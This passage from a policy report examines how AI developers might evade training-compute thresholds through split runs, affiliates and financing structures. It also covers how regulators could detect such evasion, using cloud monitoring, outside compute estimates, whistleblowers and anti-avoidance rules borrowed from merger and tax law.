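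The known cases also cannot show what share of schemes officials catch, because they include only schemes that someone discovered. Nor do they show that officials find front companies quickly, since the Houston shell company allegedly operated for eight months.

An AI threshold should be easier to enforce than chip export controls in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while chip smugglers can use any of thousands of obscure traders in several countries. But inspectors can go to the address on an invoice and count the chips, and they have no comparable physical object to look for when two companies have shared a training run.

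The comparison is closest for a foreign developer that trains on smuggled chips. If it sells a large model in the EU, the AI Act requires it to document its training compute, and an accurate figure could expose hardware it was not supposed to have. The developer would then have the same reason to understate its compute as the chip buyer had to hide the purchase, and the front companies that bought the chips would already have hidden the records that could contradict a false figure.

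## Can split or under-reported training be detected?

Two companies that share a training run leave records, because data centres have to reserve, connect and power the chips and bill for their use. A monitor could probably use these records to find most large training runs in rented data centres, but nobody has tried this on real frontier training. Evidence from outside a company can show that it has enough chips to cross a threshold, but is usually too imprecise to show whether a particular model crossed it.

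Compute structuring is named after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add up the cash that one person, or anyone acting for that person, brings in on the same day. Three same-day deposits of $9,000 therefore count as $27,000. To add up computing jobs in the same way, a monitor has to recognise which jobs are training and know who is behind them.

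### Adding up a customer's jobs

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the most detailed method. It is meant to find a large training run that looks like a series of smaller jobs, several separate jobs running at once, or some other kind of work. The method builds on the proposal to use cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, which Fist co-wrote.

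Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. They also assume that these companies know who their customers are, can record the main technical features of each job without reading the customer's code or data, and share records of large jobs with each other or with a central body. Finally, they assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because taking longer would leave it behind its rivals. They would count monitoring as a success if it forced an evader to take three years or more.

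Cloud companies already collect most of the technical data for billing and maintenance, so the assumption about recording is fairly safe. The assumption about sharing is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that companies share only some of the data and that the main obstacle is political, and the American proposals to make cloud companies report on customers never took effect. The number of suppliers is also growing. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were renting from at least six companies, including SpaceX and Oracle. The method doesn't depend on an exact number of suppliers, but each new one adds another set of records to combine.

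The first step is to sort the jobs. The cloud company measures a job's total operations, its speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines, meaning how much data they can exchange each second. Bandwidth matters because chips that train a large model together normally have to exchange updates constantly. A job counts as training if it exceeds a set level on all three measures or if the customer declares it to be training. It counts as "potentially training" if it exceeds the level on only one or two. The monitor ignores all other jobs.

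Seferis and Fist suggest recording jobs above 10^24 total operations when the legal threshold is 10^26. A monitor that recorded only jobs above the legal threshold would miss a run split into parts below it. With the lower level, a run of 10^26 operations split into ten equal parts would produce ten records of 10^25 each. The monitor would also record smaller jobs that are fast enough or use fast enough connections.

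In the second step, the monitor combines each customer's recorded jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If their total operations or combined speed is too high, an official examines them more closely.

The speed limit does much of the work. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that nobody could train a frontier model in less than three or four years without exceeding it. For 10^26 operations in three years, the limit would be

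10^26 ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

or about 2,600 H100 chips at 40% efficiency. Consider Company A and Company B from the earlier examples, which each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model. If each takes 100 days, each runs at about 6.9 × 10^18 operations per second, more than six times the limit. The monitor would flag both companies even if it had no idea that they were connected.

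A limit this low would also flag many companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million then, including chips from other makers. That would leave more than 9 million, enough for more than 3,000 groups of 2,600 chips. Seferis and Fist think false alarms are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training, but their speed limit also applies to companies far from the frontier. A regulator would need a simple first step, such as a written question to the customer, before sending inspectors.

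### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist argue convincingly that training disguised as something else would still exceed the limits, because a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. However, serving a popular chatbot also takes an enormous number of operations. An official can use the measurements to decide where to look, but someone still has to find out what the chips were doing.

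Software can help detect split or under-reported training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that programs trained on data-centre records have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. Suppose officials screen 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are the training they are looking for, and the program classifies 95% of each group correctly. It finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the other 980, so nearly three quarters of the flagged jobs are false alarms. The accuracy figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who are trying to mislead them.

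Seferis and Fist set out possible forms of structuring and argued on paper that their method would catch each one, but they ran no trial with a cloud company. They also note that the public records available for developing such tools don't represent frontier training. The "likely feasible" in their title is therefore an engineering judgement that depends on their assumptions. The obvious next step would be a pilot with one or two willing cloud companies.

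### Knowing which customers belong together

The monitor adds up operations by customer. If Company A and Company B have the same owner but separate accounts, the monitor gets two totals of 6 × 10^25 operations, each below 10^26. The speed limit would still prompt questions, but an official who examined only Company A would find a job below the legal threshold. Only someone who knew about the common owner would have a reason to add the two totals together.

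Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies exchange coded identifiers instead of customers' legal names to protect privacy. To work against shell companies, the code would have to identify the whole corporate group, and someone would have to update it whenever a company changed owners. Since the United States has given up its register of domestic companies' owners, cloud companies would mostly depend on what customers told them about their ownership.

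The technical records could partly make up for this. Seferis and Fist look for data passing between jobs from the same customer. A central body could run the same check on jobs from different customers. If jobs from two supposedly unrelated companies exchanged large amounts of data throughout a training run, that would be a good reason to ask who owned the companies.

This check would be less useful when one company finishes its part before the other begins, because Company B then has to load Company A's model only once. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at two bytes per parameter, that means transferring about 810 gigabytes. Anyone who downloads a large public model to fine-tune it transfers a similar amount, so the transfer alone is weak evidence of split training.

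### Training across several sites

Seferis and Fist admit that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model with little or no data passing between them. The monitor would then have no technical reason to add together jobs that ran at the same time. When Seferis and Fist wrote, researchers had trained only small models with greatly reduced communication.

Companies have ordinary reasons to divide AI workloads across sites and suppliers. A single site often can't get enough electricity for the largest training runs, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. Anthropic has built software that assigns its work to different chips at different cloud companies, partly to save money and partly to avoid depending on one supplier. A monitor that treated every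 divided workload as suspicious would therefore constantly flag the leading developers.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. Decentralised training poses a legal problem as well as a technical one, because officials need a developer to hold responsible under the threshold laws. New York's wording on groups "acting in concert" might cover the contributors, but officials would still have to find them.

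They conclude that the new methods make it much more feasible to split a training run among suppliers, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. Data passing between sites might reveal such a run, but detection would be hard unless suppliers shared information. In 2025 they thought work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to keep up. They expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, because the new methods change where the computing happens without reducing how much of it a model needs.

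*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion. In its simulation, a well-funded developer could exceed every compute threshold now in law, including the American one, by using many sites that were each too small to need registration under any existing or proposed rule. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a strict international limit on AI training.

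The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the American threshold, and most of the simulation's efficiency figures come from much smaller experiments. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 operations.

Judging by Rahman's figures, this would probably be a pointless way to escape SB 53. At 10^26 operations, the hardware would cost billions of dollars, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer could lawfully train the single-centre model and stay well below the American threshold. Rahman agrees that the cost is unattractive today. The simulation matters more for an outright ban, such as the institute's proposed limit of 10^24 operations, because a developer would have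 no lawful way to get the same model.

Seferis and Fist disagree with Rahman about whether network traffic would reveal a divided training run. Seferis and Fist argue that a frontier model is so large that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a visible amount of data. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as almost useless, because they can't read encrypted traffic and the volume might not stand out. Both could be right, since a cloud company can measure the data entering and leaving one customer's job, whereas an internet provider has to distinguish that data from everyone else's traffic. Monitoring is therefore likely to work better on rented chips than on chips a developer owns.

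For owned chips, Rahman recommends a register that tracks who holds them, inspections at short notice, scrutiny of large purchases, and rewards for whistleblowers. Training across many small sites is inefficient, so it takes more chips and leaves more purchases to trace. Rahman would also require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, even those that are not especially fast, because memory limits how large a model a site can hold. This would raise an evader's costs at the EU threshold by an estimated 50%.

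A register could miss smuggled chips. Barnett warns that these may have no formal records, so neither supply records nor financial investigators would find them. Meters built into the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers started now, the meters would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034.

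### How accurate outside estimates are

Officials could also check a developer's figure against estimates by independent analysts. Epoch AI keeps the best-known public database of training compute. When a developer doesn't disclose the figure, Epoch AI estimates it by counting operations or chip-hours if it can, and otherwise from the model's scores on standard tests.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to these methods, gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column applies these ranges to a model whose training compute is best estimated at exactly 10^26 FLOP.

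| Label | Possible error in either direction | Range for a best estimate of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

The developer in the earlier example understated its total by a quarter, reporting 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26. Even the best category of outside estimate could not detect the understatement.

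Test scores are a particularly rough guide to training compute. When Epoch AI used them to estimate the compute of models for which it already knew the figure, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by as much as a factor of five within its 90% range. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out.

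The method has probably become less useful since then, because many leading models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI does not apply the method to these models because their scores depend partly on how much computing they use to answer.

Different estimation methods can also put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave GPT-4.5 a low-precision figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on test scores. In a separate estimate of the model's training cost, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and other evidence to conclude that OpenAI had probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 40% efficiency, that implies between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The first figure is below the American threshold, while the whole range from the second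 estimate is above it.

Outside estimates can settle cases that are far from the threshold. Epoch AI estimates, with high precision, that xAI's Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if this were three times too high, the model would have used about 1.5 × 10^26, so xAI could not plausibly claim to be below 10^26. The estimated range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold, so only Anthropic's own records could settle that case. A regulator could use these estimates to decide which developers to question, but it would need documents to prove a violation.

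### Chips, electricity and spending

Analysts can estimate a whole company's computing power more accurately than the compute used for one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a public tracker for five leading developers, adding to the group's trackers of chip sales and ownership. Estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents based on electrical power and 1.64 million based on cloud spending. Each has a wide margin of error, but the close match is encouraging.

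The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. Its reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about 75%. Epoch AI suggests several innocent explanations, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year. The power figure also came from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors.

Even an exact company total would provide little evidence about any one model. At 40% efficiency, 1.74 million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. OpenAI could clearly cross the threshold, but the total cannot show which of its models did. A total is more informative for a small developer. A company with only 2,600 H100s could perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, so its claim to have stayed below 10^26 would be easy to believe, unless it had started from someone else's model or rented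 more chips elsewhere.

Chip sales are an even coarser guide. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so an error of 1.5% in the quarterly estimate could hide the hardware for a frontier training run.

Power use and satellite images have a similar limit. Rahman notes that the largest data centres are impossible to hide because of their size and electricity demand. But 29,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw only about 42 megawatts, or 3% of the power Anthropic is thought to have had at the end of 2025. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, and a meter can show that the chips are busy, but neither shows whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or, as Ansari points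 out, running a climate simulation. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose more. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of the year. The prospectus also names Anthropic's main suppliers and values its deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion. A regulator could use this information to decide which suppliers to ask for records. American securities rules also require a company going public to list its significant subsidiaries and main shareholders, and the penalties for misleading investors are far heavier than those under SB 53.

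But a prospectus reports spending for the whole business. At $2 per chip-hour, a quarterly bill of $5.6 billion buys 2.8 billion chip-hours, enough for about 40 training runs of 10^26 operations, so one such run would be 2.5% of the bill. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the filing does not state how much Anthropic pays each cloud partner and that the company had not filed its computing contracts with them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, can ask for more disclosure. Figures for each partner would also help an AI regulator, which could compare them with the partners' records.

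Total spending can rise even when a new model takes less compute to train. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Experiments accounted for much of the difference. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Epoch AI still had to estimate the cost of their final training runs separately.

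### Employees as a source

The engineers who ran a job know what it was for, which investigators can't tell from a bill or a satellite image. In the earlier example, a developer could claim that the 21 million extra chip-hours went to experiments. An employee who had worked on the run could contradict this and tell investigators which files to ask for.

Rahman considers whistleblower programmes one of the most effective countermeasures to distributed training. They need no new hardware, and a developer with hundreds of sites must hire many people to install and maintain equipment, any of whom could report the training. This argument is weaker when two sister companies split training within one large data centre, because a small team might handle the transfer. It also assumes that workers know what the equipment is being used for, which a technician who maintains one site may not.

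Rahman suggests a whistleblower programme for unauthorised training runs, modelled on the SEC's, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling.

Rewards of this kind would be small under the current state laws. For California's maximum fine of $1 million, the whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid engineer to risk their career. Under the daily fines proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a 100-day violation could produce a reward of $10 million to $30 million if Congress added a reward programme.

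Legal protection may matter more to whistleblowers than money. SB 53's whistleblower protections bind frontier developers, so an engineer at a company that claims to be below the threshold of 10^26 operations may not know whether those protections apply, and might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. California and New York could protect anyone who reports a reasonable suspicion that a company has understated its training compute or hidden an affiliate, even if the company turns out to be below the threshold.

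## Can a rule catch evasion without catching ordinary company structures?

As of 2026, the largest AI developers routinely use chips and buildings that belong to separate companies, usually because they can raise money faster or more cheaply that way. Finding that a developer trained its model on chips owned by an obscure company with no staff would therefore be little evidence of evasion. An anti-evasion rule has to leave these arrangements alone and still cover a group that splits a training run to escape the law.

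### Who owns the chips, who uses them and who owes the money

Meta is building Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana, through a joint venture. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. The partners agreed to share the development cost of about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections. The chips are separate, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists Meta as their owner and user.

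The joint venture issued bonds to finance the project, and the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's books. Meta still bears much of the risk, because it will lease the campus from 2029, initially for four years, and has guaranteed part of the campus's value in case it leaves. In its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, including rent and the guarantee, compared with about $5.4 billion for its 20% share of the development cost.

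A financing company owns some of the chips used by xAI, the developer of Grok. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that it had led a $3.5 billion financing for a fund run by Valor Equity Partners. The fund was spending $5.4 billion on computing equipment to lease to an xAI subsidiary, and Valor and its investors supplied the other $1.9 billion. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* describes the special purpose vehicle that buys the chips and leases them out for five years. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February, guarantees the lease. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft of its share prospectus, lists three such leases with Valor, worth about $20.2 billion over their terms.

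xAI had a strong financial reason to use the vehicle, unrelated to AI safety law. The vehicle pays 7.375% interest on its debt, while Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reports that xAI's own secured notes carried 12.5%. On $3.5 billion, the difference is about $180 million a year. This is only a rough guide to the saving because the two debts have different terms, but it is far more than California's maximum fine under SB 53, which is $1 million.

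OpenAI's arrangement in Abilene, Texas, involves more companies. Bisnow reports that a joint venture of Blue Owl and two data-centre firms, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure, is building the site. Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion for it, including $9.6 billion in loans from JPMorgan, according to TechSpot, while Oracle committed about $40 billion to buy the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site had the equivalent of just over a million H100s. At 40% efficiency, that much hardware could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days.

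| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | User of the chips | Who owes the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta, once the site opens | The joint venture, with a guarantee from Meta |
| xAI leases | Valor's vehicle | xAI, now part of SpaceX | The vehicle, with a guarantee from SpaceX |
| Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | The site's developers, for the buildings; Oracle pays for the chips |

The company using the chips can also change. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 chips across its data centres for $1.25 billion a month. If any of Valor's chips are among them, one company owns the chips, a second leases them and a third runs its models on them. A law that attributed computing to the owner of the chips would then treat an investment fund as an AI developer. California and New York avoid this mistake by counting the computing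 a person has used to train a model. Financing vehicles therefore do little to help a developer avoid a compute threshold, though they can affect a test based on spending.

### SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities

Lawmakers can write an anti-evasion rule as a fixed rule or a purpose test. A fixed rule counts companies under common control together, whatever the reason for their structure. California and New York do this with affiliates' revenue. Under a purpose test, a court or official asks why the companies chose their structure and disregards it if they chose it to escape the law.

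SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, included a purpose test in its section on penalties. The California Legislature told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and impose joint and several liability on affiliated companies, which would have let the state collect the whole sum from any of them. A court first had to reach two conclusions:

- In developing their corporate structure, the companies had taken steps "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
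- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or prevent an injunction from working.

Suppose a parent company with $5 billion in assets trained a model through a subsidiary with only $1 million. If the training cost $139 million, the bill's maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been $13.9 million, more than the subsidiary could pay. The clause would have let the state collect from the parent if the parent had set up the subsidiary to limit what the state could collect and had acted unreasonably. If the subsidiary had held $50 million, the clause would probably not have applied to the penalty, whatever the parent's motive, because the state could have collected in full from the subsidiary.

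The two conditions would probably not have caught the xAI leases. Cheaper borrowing is a reasonable purpose, so the leases would not meet the first condition. Leasing might help to meet the second, because a developer that leases its chips has fewer assets for the state to seize.

The clause covered only who paid for a violation, not whether the law applied. Suppose Company A and Company B from the earlier examples, which each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, have one owner. If a court decided that their work did not add up to a covered model, there would be no violation and no penalty to share. The bill's wording on groups acting in concert might have helped the state, but the clause on corporate formalities would not have. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, has no such clause.

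### The merger rule against avoidance devices

American merger law has a purpose test that decides whether the law applies. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify officials before certain large mergers and then wait for a review. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *16 CFR Part 801* sets fixed rules for adding up a buyer's holdings. It also covers avoidance. If companies use a transaction or "device" to avoid notification, officials disregard it under rule 801.90 and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

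A review by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a case where the purpose test caught a structure that the fixed rules missed. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, an American company, when the reporting threshold was $15 million. It then formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership bought more Koppers shares. No partner held half of the partnership, so under the fixed rules nobody controlled it and the partnership did not have to report. Beazer later acquired the other partners' shares under terms agreed in advance. The government treated the partnership as an avoidance device, and Beazer settled in 1992 for $760,000.

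In March 2016 Toshiba needed to sell its medical business to Canon too urgently to wait for antitrust review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that a newly created special purpose company paid $900 for all the voting shares, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to take control later. On paper, neither purchase required notification. But Toshiba had received the full price, and the new company would hand over its shares for a fixed fee, however well the business performed. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each.

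The FTC staff's test is whether the benefit the companies wanted came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba may have had a legitimate wish to escape bankruptcy, but it got the money in time only because it skipped the waiting period. A structure chosen for a tax benefit is acceptable if avoiding a filing is only incidental. The staff also let a company deliberately buy just less than the threshold, because the substance of that deal is a purchase below the threshold.

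Under the same reasoning, the rule would not apply to an AI developer that stopped a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it admitted that it wanted to avoid the paperwork. The rule would apply to an owner that split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations between two subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, because in substance there was one run. It would not apply if the owner had split the work so that each subsidiary could borrow against its own data centre.

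The single question does not settle every case. HSF Kramer imagines a company in which two investors own 49% each and an outsider owns 2%, solely so that neither investor holds the 50% that would trigger a filing. The firm considers this lawful if the outsider really keeps the 2%, and an avoidance device if the investors have arranged to buy it later. Both versions could count as avoidance under the FTC's question about motive, but the agency's requirement that the substance of the deal be reportable supports the firm's distinction.

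### The tax doctrine of economic substance

Beazer, Canon and Toshiba all settled, so no court decided how far the merger rule reaches in their cases. Tax law has a decided case, *Gregory v. Helvering*, from 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares, and she wanted to sell them without paying the tax due on a dividend. She created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it so that the shares passed to her. Each step followed the wording of a tax exemption for company reorganisations, but the Supreme Court ruled against her because the second company had no business purpose.

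HSF Kramer defends careful deal-making by citing Judge Learned Hand's remark that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. Hand wrote this in the appeals court's Gregory decision, where he also ruled against Gregory. Taxpayers may choose the cheaper of two real transactions, but they cannot claim the benefit of a transaction that exists only on paper.

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. Because the transaction must change the taxpayer's position, the doctrine depends less on intent. Applied to AI, it would distinguish a sister company that has its own engineers and customers and the right to keep the model from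 one that exists for the 100 days of a training run and then hands the model back.

### Both rules applied to the xAI leases

A fixed rule based on control would probably treat Valor's vehicle and SpaceX as unrelated. Elon Musk held about 84% of SpaceX's votes after its share sale. Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board and Valor's funds own about 7% of one class of SpaceX shares, which gives them influence but not control. This hardly matters for California's and New York's thresholds, because xAI's use of the chips counts no matter who owns them, and SpaceX's revenue is far above $500 million.

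Whether a developer buys or leases its chips could matter under the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that measures spending over 36 months. Suppose a developer with plenty of revenue has spent $5 billion on AI development, not counting chips. If it buys $5.4 billion of chips for training, its total is $10.4 billion, above the bill's $10 billion threshold for the top tier. If it instead leases the same chips for $6.6 billion, in equal payments over five years, only about $4 billion of the rent falls within any 36 months. Its total is then about $9 billion, and it stays in the middle tier. The result would change if a court held that the developer had "incurred" the whole rent when it signed the lease.

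A purpose test would not correct this, because the developer leased the chips to borrow more cheaply. Treating anyone with a board seat as an affiliate would cover too many companies, because it would add Valor and every unrelated company Valor controls to SpaceX's group.

Accountants handle this problem better by establishing who controls the equipment, which doesn't require proving a motive. Roytburg reports that SpaceX's accounts treat the Valor deals as a "failed sale leaseback" because the xAI subsidiary kept effective control of the chips. SpaceX therefore records about $9 billion as its own debt. An AI law could similarly count leased chips as if their user had bought them.

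However, a law should not simply follow how companies consolidate their accounts. Meta leaves the Hyperion venture out of its consolidated accounts because it does not control decisions about finding future tenants or selling the buildings. Those decisions determine the investors' returns but have nothing to do with who trains a model there.

### Both rules applied to a start-up

Suppose a start-up earns $60 million a year and has trained a model using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns part of the start-up. The table compares a fixed rule that treats a 25% owner as an affiliate, as Ball's draft federal bill does, with a purpose test like the merger rule.

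| The cloud company's stake | Fixed 25% rule | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, bought to win a large customer | Affiliates | Separate |
| 24%, chosen to stay below 25% and kept | Separate | Probably separate |
| 24%, with an agreement to buy 6% more once the model is out | Separate | Affiliates |

The fixed rule classifies the start-up as a large developer because of the 30% stake, even if the cloud company has no say in its training. It doesn't cover the agreement to buy more shares later, although that closely resembles what Beazer did. The purpose test gives a more sensible result in both cases, but only if officials find the agreement.

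The purpose test does worse when the companies share the training. Suppose instead that the start-up stops at 6 × 10^25 operations and licenses the model to the cloud company, which uses 6 × 10^25 more to adapt it for its customers. Neither company is trying to evade the threshold, so a purpose test would leave the two totals separate. But their motives don't affect how dangerous the finished model is. A safety law should therefore use a fixed rule to count the computing used to train a model, and keep a purpose test for arrangements that the fixed rule misses.

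### Uncertainty and advance rulings

Companies object that they cannot plan under a purpose test. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired many of its key staff. The companies apparently did not notify officials, because the FTC has long held that neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring is reportable. In March 2026 two senators suggested that Nvidia might have broken rule 801.90. HSF Kramer disagrees, because Groq still operates and can license its technology to others. Informed readers can thus disagree about how the rule applies to such a large deal, even though officials have enforced it since the 1980s.

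An AI regulator could reduce the uncertainty by giving advance rulings. A developer would describe its planned structure in confidence and learn whether the regulator would count the companies together. FTC staff already publish informal views on the merger rules. In November 2025 the agency also warned the drug maker Novo Nordisk that the structure of its proposed purchase of a rival resembled Canon's. There are so few frontier developers that an AI office could answer each request individually.

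Such advice is only useful if companies can rely on it. In the FTC's *Seeing the Whole Picture on Avoidance Devices*, the staff withdrew guidance from 2003 saying that special dividends could never be avoidance devices. A ruling for an AI developer should bind the regulator for a fixed period, as long as the developer described the facts truthfully.

### The cost to investment

Lenders would charge more if they feared having to pay a developer's fines. One extra percentage point on the $3.5 billion debt behind the xAI lease would cost $35 million a year, more than the $30 million in combined state fines calculated earlier for a developer that neglected its duties. In June 2026 Apollo (2026) announced a much larger deal, an initial $35 billion financing for a Broadcom platform, whose first investment will expand Anthropic's computing capacity.

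A legislature could protect this lending by exempting any company that only owns, finances or leases out equipment and has no say in what its customers train. The exemption should not cover a company that also holds the model's weights or employs the people who train it.

A rule could also set a minimum size for its anti-evasion clause, so that small firms and university projects don't have to worry about it. The minimum should apply to the combined training, not to each company's share. If the clause ignored every share below 10^25 operations, an owner could avoid it by dividing a run of 1.08 × 10^26 operations among twelve companies that each performed 9 × 10^24.

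### Proving intent

Few companies write down that they chose a structure to escape a law. HSF Kramer lists other signs of evasion that officials have relied on in merger cases, such as one company acting as another's agent with no real stake of its own, or ownership changing hands as soon as the review is over. In an AI case, officials could look for a subsidiary that has no other business and gives up the model once training ends.

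Another sign used in the merger cases, who bears the financial risk, would mislead an AI regulator because it reveals little about who is training a model. Officials argued that Canon was the true owner of the medical business because it bore the risk of loss. Meta also bears far more risk at Hyperion than its 20% stake suggests, but it does so to help the venture borrow.

Investigations of motive can also take longer than the two years officials spent on Megaspeed. The government sued Canon and Toshiba more than three years after their deal, and it sued Beazer nearly five years after Beazer began buying Koppers shares. The $5 million that Canon and Toshiba paid together was less than 0.1% of the deal's price, so delaying the review might have been worth it even if they had expected to lose the lawsuit.

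A rebuttable presumption would shorten disputes over whether related companies are one developer. If companies with a common owner together used more than 10^26 operations on one model, the law would treat them as a single developer unless they proved that they had worked independently. The companies hold the contracts and emails, so they could prove this more easily than officials could disprove it. Until they did, they would have to publish their safety framework. If the presumption was wrong, they would have done some unnecessary paperwork, which is a much smaller burden than a delayed merger.

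### What lawmakers have proposed for AI

California and New York have enacted fixed rules for affiliates' revenue, and New York has also added wording on groups acting in concert. SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities never became law. The EU uses a rebuttable presumption to decide whether a model is dangerous, not whether two companies are really one developer. AI laws commonly use minimum sizes to limit who must comply, but not to limit an anti-evasion clause.

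The remaining measures come from other fields. No AI safety bill is known to include a purpose test for deciding whether the law applies, a version of the economic substance doctrine, binding advance rulings on company structures or an exemption for financing vehicles. New York's new office could introduce some of these by rule, but California would need a new law.
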